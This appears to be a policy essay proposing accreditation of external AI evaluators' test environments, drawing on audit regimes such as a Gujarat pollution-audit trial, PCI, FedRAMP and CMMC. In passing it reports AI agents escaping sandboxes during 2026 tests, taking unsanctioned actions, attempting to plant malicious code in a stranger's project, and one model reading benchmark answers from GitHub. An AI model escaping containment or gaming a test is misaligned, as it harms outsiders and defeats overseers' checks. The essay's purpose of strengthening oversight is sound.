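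Even if a company gives up the veto, readers may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, could state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That argument would be weaker for an incident report, because the firewall rules of a faulty test environment are of little use to a competitor.

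Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the wider field.

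Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's standard policy of refusing payment helps with financial independence. Operational independence is harder because METR's team works on Anthropic's laptops and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic compares the team to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, although a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

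Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who went to OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Without them, an auditor's verdict would rest on private judgement, so Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public. This argument applies fully to claims about why Mythos 5 acted as it did, but much less to containment, where an outsider with access to the environment can test for a route to the internet and publish the result for others to check.

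## How well accreditation and paid audits work in other industries

An auditor with a reliable way to measure something can still report a false result. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that about 29% of auditors' pollution readings at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, even though the auditors had standard measurement procedures. The plants chose and paid the auditors. In every audit market the researchers knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

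Anyone who sets up accreditation for AI test environments will probably borrow from existing schemes, so it helps to know which parts of them are supported by evidence.

### The chain of assurance

Customers can seldom inspect a supplier's systems themselves, so they rely on an assessor, an organisation that checks suppliers against a published standard. To give customers a reason to trust the assessor, an accreditation body examines its competence and impartiality and formally recognises it. This work is called conformity assessment. FedRAMP's *3PAO Program Description*, which explains the US government's scheme for checking cloud services, follows an international standard in defining it as showing that a product, process, system, person or body meets specified requirements.

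Separate international standards cover accreditation bodies (ISO/IEC 17011), organisations that carry out inspections (ISO/IEC 17020) and testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025). Accreditation bodies in different countries assess one another, and those that pass accept one another's decisions.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a US programme for defence contractors, was designed with oversight at every level. The Defense Department approves a single accreditation body, the Cyber AB. The Cyber AB approves assessors, who certify contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The federal rule in eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body* requires other accreditation bodies to review the Cyber AB's competence.

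The accreditation chain does not have to be complete at the start. The Cyber AB has 24 months from the department's approval to pass that review, and assessors have 27 months from their authorisation to meet ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. An assessor can therefore issue certificates for more than two years before anyone has confirmed that it meets the standard. A new programme needs some leeway to begin, but customers see the same certificate whether or not the assessor's compliance has been confirmed.

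### Five regimes compared

| Regime | Who picks and pays the assessor | What the assessor examines | How often | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025) | The laboratory pays an accreditation body, often the only one in its country | Methods, equipment, staff and results | At least every two years | The laboratory can lose its accreditation, or keep it for fewer tests |
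| Payment cards | The merchant or payment firm | Systems that handle card data | Yearly for the largest merchants | The firm must fix the fault to be compliant |
| FedRAMP | The cloud provider | The security of a cloud service | Before certification, then periodically | The provider can miss or lose certification |
| CMMC, Level 2 | The contractor | 110 security requirements | Every three years | The contractor cannot win contracts that require the certificate |
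| TIBER-EU | The bank, under an authority's supervision | Critical live systems | At least every three years | The bank plans repairs, and there is no pass mark |

Laboratory accreditation applies to named tests, so a laboratory's accreditation to measure lead in water does not cover testing concrete. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. A laboratory with a badly adjusted instrument would do poorly, even if its paperwork were excellent.

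The chain is shorter for payment cards, where one industry body, the PCI Security Standards Council, both writes the security standard and approves the assessors. Its *Qualification Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) forbid assessors from assessing companies they control or have invested in. But assessors may assess a client whose firewall or other security product they made, configured or manage, if they disclose this in their report. They may therefore have to report faults in their own firm's work.

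According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *QSA Remediation Statement*, the first of eight principles for assessors is to "uphold the best interest of the assessor client". The client is the merchant, not the shoppers whose card numbers are at risk. The merchant has a long-term interest in learning about its weaknesses, but also a short-term interest in passing the assessment.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, has a separate body, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), accredit its assessors. Under rules that FedRAMP (2026) introduced in the summer, A2LA reviews each assessor every year and reassesses it fully every two years. An assessor has 75 days to correct any problems. It must complete at least two assessments every two years, which keeps firms that have stopped practising off the list. If FedRAMP revokes an assessor's recognition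 twice, the assessor can never regain it.

FedRAMP bars an assessor from assessing a cloud service within two years of advising on it. CMMC has a similar three-year ban that applies to individuals as well as firms. Both rules stop assessors from assessing work they recently advised on, but neither changes who pays for the assessment.

eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* requires a government team to assess the security of every C3PAO's own systems, a check that the other regimes lack. Each assessment a C3PAO conducts needs at least two certified assessors, and someone outside the team reviews its quality. C3PAOs keep their records for six years, twice as long as the payment-card rules require.

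TIBER-EU is a framework for testing the defences of banks and other financial firms. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes tests in which ethical hackers, known as a red team, carry out realistic attacks on live production systems, based on intelligence about actual attackers. Each test is tailored to the firm but follows a common framework so that authorities across the EU will accept the result (European Central Bank, 2025).

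EU law requires these tests at least every three years, and the ECB is the responsible authority for the largest banks, as Regulation Tomorrow explains. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 · Article 26*, an unofficial guide to the law, adds that a test runs for at least 12 weeks without the bank's defenders knowing. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the results together. The authority then issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly, but this does not certify that the bank is secure.

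### The randomised trial in Gujarat

These regimes differ in many ways, so comparing their results would not show which rules matter. Duflo and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to test a set of rules in an experiment.

Gujarat had required outside audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Auditors visited each plant three times a year and sent their readings to the regulator. The rules already included many of the usual safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reporting.

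The system still produced unreliable information, as regulators, auditors and plants all agreed before the trial. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

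- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

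Even a 20% chance of a repeat check is a serious deterrent for an auditor who lies often. If each visit is independently selected for a repeat check, an auditor who falsifies the results of ten visits has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding any repeat check.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran repeat checks at plants under the old rules. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as compliant, but 59% of the repeat readings were over the limit. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where a plant could pass without looking suspiciously clean. Auditors put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat checks.

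Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported about 85% of readings as compliant, while the repeat checks found that about 56% were. If the repeat checks are right, at least a third of the "compliant" readings were wrong. Under the new rules, at least about 8% were wrong by the same calculation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the new rules simply attracted more honest firms.

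Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

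The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. More honest audits changed a plant's behaviour only if the plant had reason to fear the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

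The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot establish how much each contributed. Two comparisons provide some evidence, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent repeat check at one of those plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, for example, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings.

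The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Pollution is also easier to audit than computer security, because two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Two competent hackers may find different weaknesses in the same network, so a disagreement between them would be weaker evidence that one had cheated.

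There is some evidence of the same conflict of interest in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Failures higher up the chain

Accreditation can fail when nobody checks the accreditation body's work. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined how 11 CMMC assessors had gained their authorisation. Each had to meet 12 requirements, but officials had properly confirmed only ten.

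The Cyber AB had authorised all 11 assessment organisations without adequately verifying that they had a certified assessor and a certified quality lead on staff or under contract. In four cases, it had not verified that the quality lead was certified. In two, it had not made sure that a signed agreement and code of conduct were on file. The Inspector General attributed these gaps to the Defense Department's lack of a process for checking the Cyber AB's decisions.

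The audit found that the department could not be sure these assessors were qualified, which is the assurance that accreditation is supposed to provide. It did not find that they were incompetent or that they had wrongly certified anyone. The government's own assessments of the assessors' computer security had generally worked. When the Inspector General published the report, five of its ten recommendations were unresolved, including one for a quality assurance process.

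CMMC also had too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that there were only about 100, while experts thought the programme needed thousands to bring down waiting times and fees. Outside assessments were due to become compulsory for many contractors on 10 November 2026. In July the Pentagon suspended that requirement and began a 60-day review, partly because of the cost to smaller firms, according to *CMMC* (Alspach, 2026).

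The security requirements still apply, but the DoD CIO, the department's information office, states that the programme may require only self-assessments while it is paused. A strict scheme with too few assessors can therefore give customers less assurance than a modest one with enough. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems.

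In a proposal to revise its requirements, FedRAMP described a persistent problem with accredited assessors' reports falling short of its standards for documentation and accurate testing. Its 2026 rules list accurate and complete testing among the standards that assessors must meet, and let FedRAMP demand a correction plan from those that do not.

Regulators can also withdraw approval. According to Dark Reading, the PCI Council revoked the status of an assessor called CSO in August 2011 after CSO failed to correct its practices to the Council's satisfaction. Such cases are hard to interpret because, if they are rare, most assessors may be doing good work or the Council may be missing bad work.

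### Certificates that did not prevent harm

The US retailer Target said it was certified in September 2013 as meeting the payment-card standard. About two months later, attackers began stealing roughly 40 million card numbers from its tills. There are several possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy. The assessor may have missed a weakness, the weakness may have appeared after the assessment, or Target may have met every requirement of a standard that did not cover what the attackers did.

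To measure how well certification prevents breaches, researchers would have to compare breach rates at certified companies with those at similar uncertified companies. They cannot conclude that certification is useless from a list of certified companies that attackers later breached, because large companies are more likely both to need a certificate and to attract attackers.

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) fraudulently filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, between 1998 and 2008 TÜV visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

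French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the implants. The court held that certifiers had no general duty under EU law to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they did have to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV could therefore have followed the usual procedure at every visit and still missed the fraud.

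The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. This addresses the weakness of planned visits, because a manufacturer can prepare its files for one much more easily than it can replace the products in its warehouse.

### Paperwork and live systems

An audit of paperwork can establish that a company has a rule, that someone is responsible for it, and that there are records of staff following it. Those records may cover a whole year, while a live test covers only the days it runs. But paperwork is weak evidence about the system itself. Payment-card assessors keep screenshots, configuration files and interview notes, any of which can be out of date or describe the wrong machine.

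An auditor can check a company's claims against its suppliers' invoices, which are harder to fake than the company's own records because suppliers produce them for their own purposes. In the PIP case, the patient who brought the claim argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that the company was not using the approved gel.

A live test can reveal undocumented faults. If a company relies on separating its card systems from the rest of its network, the payment-card standard requires testers to try to cross that boundary at least once a year and after any significant change. TIBER-EU tests go further by not telling defenders about the test, so they cannot prepare for it. As with isolation probes, a failed attack rules out only the routes that the testers tried.

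Neither method reveals much about the time between assessments. Suppose a fault starts on a random date and lasts six months, about as long as Irregular's open connection did. Even a perfect assessor would have only a 50% chance of catching it with a one-day assessment every year, and about a 17% chance with one every three years.

Overseers must also choose between paperwork and live tests when they check the assessors. The PCI Council's audits cover assessors' reports, supporting documents and quality manuals. These audits can expose a careless process, but an assessor may miss a weakness and still have a complete file. The engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution again, so they could find errors that a reviewer would not see in a well-written report.

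Repeat measurement costs more than reading reports. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost of their reforms at about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on reducing pollution, and the benefits at about $7,300 per plant, though they call these estimates tentative. An overseer with many reports can look for suspicious patterns before deciding where to repeat measurements. In Gujarat, it would have made sense to start with the plants whose reported readings clustered just below the limit.

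### Which features have evidence behind them

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A third party assigns the assessor, pays a fixed fee and orders repeat checks | A randomised trial of the whole package in Gujarat |
| Higher pay for accuracy | A jump in reported pollution when it began, without a randomised comparison |
| Penalties for the audited organisation | Pollution fell most where the regulator's penalties were harshest |
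| Unannounced visits and tests of the product or live system | Individual cases such as PIP, and their use as part of the Gujarat package |
| A ban on assessing a client soon after advising it | Custom: two years in FedRAMP and three in CMMC |
| Limits on how long an auditor keeps a client | Custom: Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports |
| Fixed intervals between assessments | Custom: between one and three years in the security schemes |
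| Accreditation and staff qualifications | Mostly custom: Gujarat's auditors had certificates |

The evidence is strongest for changing who chooses and pays the assessor while also checking the assessor's work. Nobody has tested central payment alone. A client could still offer the assessor money on the side, and without repeat checks, probably nobody would find out.

Duflo and colleagues suggest giving randomly assigned auditors longer assignments where they need a lot of time to learn a client's business. They also note that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, but doubt that this is enough without oversight.

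The usual features may still be useful. A ban on assessing one's own advice is sensible, even though nobody has shown that three years works better than two. The Gujarat trial included no plants without the old safeguards, so those safeguards may have prevented even worse reporting. Qualifications presumably matter too, because an honest assessor who cannot recognise a fault is of little help. But the audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in Gujarat held the same certificates throughout, and they still reported less pollution at plants that paid them.

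## Accreditation requirements for external AI evaluators

External AI evaluators do not yet need any certificate. An evaluator can run a powerful model with reduced safeguards in an environment that no outsider has approved, if the developer agrees. Lawmakers and industry groups have written a good deal about outside testing, but mostly about what evaluators may see and whether they are independent.

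### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, signatories should have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and should give those evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code does not define. To qualify, evaluators need relevant expertise, sound information security and an agreement to protect confidential material. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

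The security condition mainly protects the developer's secrets. The code also mentions sandboxes around models, but as a defence against insiders and models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems. An evaluator could probably meet all these conditions even if its test network were open to the internet.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which IAPP's *A View from DC* describes as similar transparency laws, place duties on developers, not evaluators. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. California sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-ins during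 Irregular's tests would probably not have been reportable, because there is no sign that anyone was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of a model's hacking ability is probably not a covered audit, so Irregular could probably have run the same tests under this law without registering.

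Other US governments are still deciding what to do. IAPP reports that the Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which requires independent audits. Virginia's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of verification organisations, including whether the state could license them, with a report due by 1 November 2026. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, created a voluntary framework for giving the federal government early access to models. ComplexDiscovery notes that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of model development or release.

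### Guidance and voluntary standards

In July 2026, the month in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first incidents, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators. The network consists of ten governments and government bodies, including the UK, the US and the EU. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes agent testing, including how to configure a sandbox. The members discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents when they met in Seoul that month, according to the UK AI Security Institute, which had just released an engineering playbook for evaluators.

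US guidance is also at an early stage. The standards agency NIST (2026) announced in February that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had drafted practices for automated benchmark tests. In August, NIST was asking for comments on a broader evaluation framework that covers agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). CAISI appears not to have issued guidance on sealing test environments since the July incidents.

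The best-known voluntary standard is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. The *Governance* page of Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the forum, dates the standard to December 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, open methods, and sensitive information. SecureBio asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters, but its published practices do not cover sealing the environment in which it runs them. This omission may matter little for many biology tests, but it would matter a great deal if an evaluator testing hacking ability followed the same standard and assumed that it covered everything.

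| Instrument | Force | Access or independence | Safety of the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance | Yes | Mainly protects the developer's model and secrets |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Law, in New York from 2027 | Mainly disclosure | No specific duty for evaluators |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with a registry by 2029 | Approval and registration of auditors | Capability tests probably fall outside the registry |
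| International Network's guidance | Voluntary | Mainly evaluation methods | Outside its scope |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Voluntary | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's rules for partners | Commitment that Anthropic asks of partners | No | Yes |
| Australian government's guidance | Advice | Not its subject | Yes |

In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* observed that AI had no broadly accepted benchmarks for safe external evaluations, whereas nuclear energy had international guidelines and national regulators. Test environments still largely lack such benchmarks. A developer's own rules and one government's advice cover isolation, but neither amounts to accreditation.

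### A proposal for accrediting test environments

The requirements below are a proposal, and no existing scheme combines them. Experts quoted in Red Sky Alliance's *Are AI Tests, Safety Risks?* have already called for independent audits of evaluation environments before anyone runs a model in them. One noted that in several of the 2026 cases, nobody caught the problem when it happened.

An accreditation should cover a specific type of environment and level of risk, just as a laboratory's accreditation covers specific tests. The risk depends mainly on what the model can do and which safeguards the developer has removed. In AISI's July test, two of the seven models accounted for all the unsanctioned actions. Anthropic believes its public safeguards would have blocked what Claude did at Irregular.

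| Tier | Tests it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models that answer questions and cannot run commands | A written declaration |
| 2 | Agents with their public safeguards on, or weak agents without them | Automatic isolation probes before every run |
| 3 | Agents that can find and exploit flaws unaided, with reduced safeguards, in a sealed environment | Everything in tier 2, plus witnessed tests, live monitoring, surprise rechecks and an attack on the sandbox by the model |
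| 4 | The same agents with any internet access | Everything in tier 3, plus approval for each test and a person watching throughout |

Nobody knows exactly what a new model can do before testing it, so the model should start in the same tier as the developer's strongest earlier model and move down only if the test results justify it. Raftari would also require approval for large reasoning budgets and for many agents working in parallel, because both let agents search more widely for ways to escape containment.

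The next table ties each requirement to the failure or evidence behind it.

| Requirement | What it should produce | Failure or evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessed isolation test | A log from the assessor's own server, with no traffic from the sealed environment | Irregular's open connection went unnoticed for about six months |
| Proof before each run | A passing result, without which the agent cannot start | Four of Anthropic's prompts wrongly denied that there was internet access |
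| Complete logs | Transcripts that account for all use of the model | Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Notice within 24 hours to the accreditation body and affected customers | Irregular heard from Anthropic three days after Anthropic had identified the incidents |
| Surprise rechecks | A repeat of some tests by a different assessor | Repeat checks were part of the package that cut false reports in Gujarat |
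| Suspension | A halt until the evaluator has fixed the cause | OpenAI resumed hacking tests in July, and agents were back online a day later |
| Assignment and payment by a third party | An assessor with no reason to please the evaluator | Auditors in Gujarat reported less pollution at plants that chose and paid them |
| Equal duties for developers and governments | The same tests in their own environments | The OpenAI and AISI incidents did not involve a contractor's network |

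For the witnessed test, the assessor should choose which machines to probe, including the practice targets, and supply the outside server that the probes try to reach. An evaluator that chose both could demonstrate its best environment and leave the others unexamined. The assessor should also open a route on purpose and see whether the evaluator's own check detects it. This tests the check more rigorously than watching it pass in an environment prepared for the visit.

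The developer can require the proof before each run because it controls access to the model. Its systems could issue a key for a single run only after receiving a passing result and a digital fingerprint of the configuration. Raftari proposes a similar authorisation, which can expire and without which the control software refuses every action. Its record would name the model version, the permitted targets and network routes, the stop conditions, and the people responsible. An evaluator could still get a key by falsifying a record, but one that skipped the check out of haste or forgetfulness could not start the run.

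The developer's records can also show whether the evaluator's logs are complete. A developer knows how many requests it received with each key, so the evaluator should be able to match every request to a transcript. Unmatched requests would reveal missing transcripts or a stolen key, such as the one an attacker used for three weeks at METR. Evaluators should keep transcripts and network logs for at least two years, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

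Near misses need a definition, because without one evaluators will report only the least embarrassing incidents. A workable definition covers any unintended route out of an environment, whether or not an agent used it, and any use of a permitted route for a purpose the test did not allow. ComplexDiscovery describes an example from the summer of 2026. The US testing firm Frontier Security had allowed some network access for maintaining software packages, which left the code-hosting site GitHub reachable. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, downloaded a benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answers.

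The episode spoiled a test result but harmed no outsider, so a register of break-ins would omit it. But AISI's agents used GitHub when they tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project, and another evaluator might have learned from Frontier's mistake in time. The accreditation body should publish near misses along with the number of environments checked. Over time, these figures would provide the missing base rate for open networks.

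The accreditation body should not punish evaluators for prompt reports. If an evaluator finds an open route, closes it and reports it within a day, the body should suspend only the affected template until it passes a recheck. If an assessor finds an open route that the evaluator's check missed, the body should suspend every environment with the same design. An evaluator that conceals a fault or switches off the check should lose its whole accreditation. Raftari argues that tests should resume only after the operators have addressed the cause of the failure and a supervised attack has confirmed the repair. Anthropic did something comparable in its own training, requiring every repaired environment to pass a new certification before reuse.

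The accreditation body should assign assessors at random from those qualified for the tier and pay them a fixed fee from a common fund. Developers would pay for most of the fund, since they benefit from the tests and decide which safeguards to remove. A second assessor would repeat about a fifth of the tests without notice, the same share as in Gujarat.

Developers' internal tests need to meet the same requirements. Anthropic says it follows its partner rules internally, but an outsider cannot confirm this from a blog post, and Anthropic's own scan found misconfigured sandboxes. Government evaluators should not be exempt either. A separate agency could supply assessors who hold the necessary security clearance. Tier 4 requires approval for each test because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

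### Why a yearly sample is not enough

An accreditation body could save money by sending an assessor once a year to check a random sample of environments. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of them are open to the internet. If exactly 1% were open, the chance that *n* random checks would all find a sealed environment is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The assessor needs enough checks to bring that chance down to 5%:

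0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That makes 299 checks without a single fault. If the assessor finds one fault, the required number rises to 473.

| Share of open environments to rule out, with 95% confidence | Random checks needed without a fault |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

An assessor who checked 20 environments a year would take about 15 years to check 299, and the evaluator would have replaced most of its environments long before then. The formula also assumes a very large number of environments. An evaluator with only 200 would need 155 clean checks, so the assessor might as well check all 200.

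If an evaluator copied its environments from one template, even the full sample of 299 clean checks is good evidence about that template but weak evidence about the next one. Many good evaluators would also fail under this rule. An evaluator with 0.5% of its environments open, half the permitted share, has only about a 22% chance of 299 clean checks.

Checking a sample of environments can estimate the number of faults, but it removes few of them. If an evaluator sets up 10,000 environments in a year and 1% of them are open, a sample of 299 would find about three of the 100 open ones. An automatic probe that ran in every environment and caught 95% of faults would find about 95 before the agent started.

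The assessor's time is therefore better spent testing the automatic check. The same arithmetic applies if the assessor plants faults and counts how many the check misses. If the check catches all 59 planted faults, the assessor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of faults of that kind. An assessor who plants 59 open web connections learns nothing about name lookups or package mirrors, so the planted faults have to cover every kind of route, including new kinds as incidents reveal them.

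Surprise visits would still be necessary, because an evaluator under pressure could disable the check, or run it in one environment and start the agent in another. But the visits can be few, because they only have to deter cheating and confirm that the check runs, and no longer have to find every open network.

### Rival proposals for auditing AI developers

Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Most published proposals concern audits of the developer and its models. Some could include a scheme for test environments, and others would increase the need for one.

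The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft in Congress, would put CAISI's director in charge of licensing and overseeing verification organisations. Large developers would have to obtain an audit from one of these organisations and report critical safety incidents to CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP adds that the audits would be twice-yearly and that the verification organisations would receive a liability shield. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill, defines a developer's safety framework in terms of catastrophic risks. If incident reporting used a similar threshold, a break-in at a small company might not have to be reported.

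*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, an advocate of independent verification organisations, praises the federal draft for requiring these organisations to examine models directly with their own tools. This would make audits more informative, but more outside firms would be running powerful models, each in its own sandbox that could be misconfigured. A law that requires such tests should therefore also require the firms to prove that their sandboxes are sealed.

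Fathom also compares how the proposals would stop a dangerous model. The federal draft would let attorneys general ask a court for an order. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a release if an outside assessment found the risk unacceptable, while OpenAI's would give the government an advisory role. All of these powers concern deployment, but every break-in in the 2026 record happened during testing. Accreditation therefore has to take effect earlier, when the developer gives an evaluator access.

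A liability shield is a questionable incentive for an assessor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. The certifier in the breast-implant case never had the product tested. If legislators offer a shield, they could limit it to assessors that ran the live tests and reported their findings.

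The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat reforms. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Because the fee would be opt-in, a developer that disliked its auditor's findings might be able to leave. Test environments would fit well into this scheme if participation were a condition of testing models with reduced safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a more modest pooled fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. An assessor's fee would then not depend on any single client, but the industry as a whole would keep considerable influence.

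Another approach is to embed evaluators inside a developer, with access similar to that of its staff. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for protection from retaliation, the same access as highly privileged employees, and no other significant business between evaluator and developer. It covers developers' safeguards and operational practices, so an embedded team could also check internal sandboxes. The team would not automatically see a contractor's network, where seven of the nine incidents in the 2026 record took place.

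Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Apollo is mainly interested in whether models covertly work against their developers, which is hard to test. A claim such as "No machine in this test can reach the internet" would suit the method much better, because one successful probe would disprove it.

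The non-profit AVERI is working on standards for auditing whole companies. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, and more than 30 co-authors published a detailed framework for such audits in January. Company-wide audits could examine how a developer selects contractors and who has the authority to stop a test, but they would be a slow way to find a single faulty network rule.

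Who should accredit evaluators is still an open question. CAISI has technical knowledge, but it also tests models, so a separate body would need to assess CAISI's own environments. Existing accreditation bodies have decades of experience with laboratories but little with agents. The UK's national accreditation service and an association of testing firms have formed a consortium on AI, which IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, has joined. A practical arrangement would have an accreditation body run the scheme and a technical panel with hacking experience write the tests.

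### Objections to accreditation

Cost is the most immediate problem. A shortage of assessors, like the one in the US programme for defence contractors, could leave a few large firms with all the work. It could also delay tests of models that developers want to release within days. Small evaluators matter because they ask questions that developers and big contractors may neglect.

The tiers would reduce this burden, since an organisation that only puts questions to a model would only have to file a declaration. A small organisation that tests models' hacking abilities could rent an accredited environment and concentrate on designing its tests, although a fault in a shared environment would affect every evaluator using it. A blanket exemption for small organisations would be unwise because the risk comes from the model, and a researcher with a personal cloud server can run the same model as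 a large firm.

Raftari accepts that the proposed framework's complexity would be hard to justify if simpler controls worked equally well at lower cost. An accreditation body could test this possibility by randomly varying how often it rechecks evaluators and comparing how many open routes it finds at each frequency.

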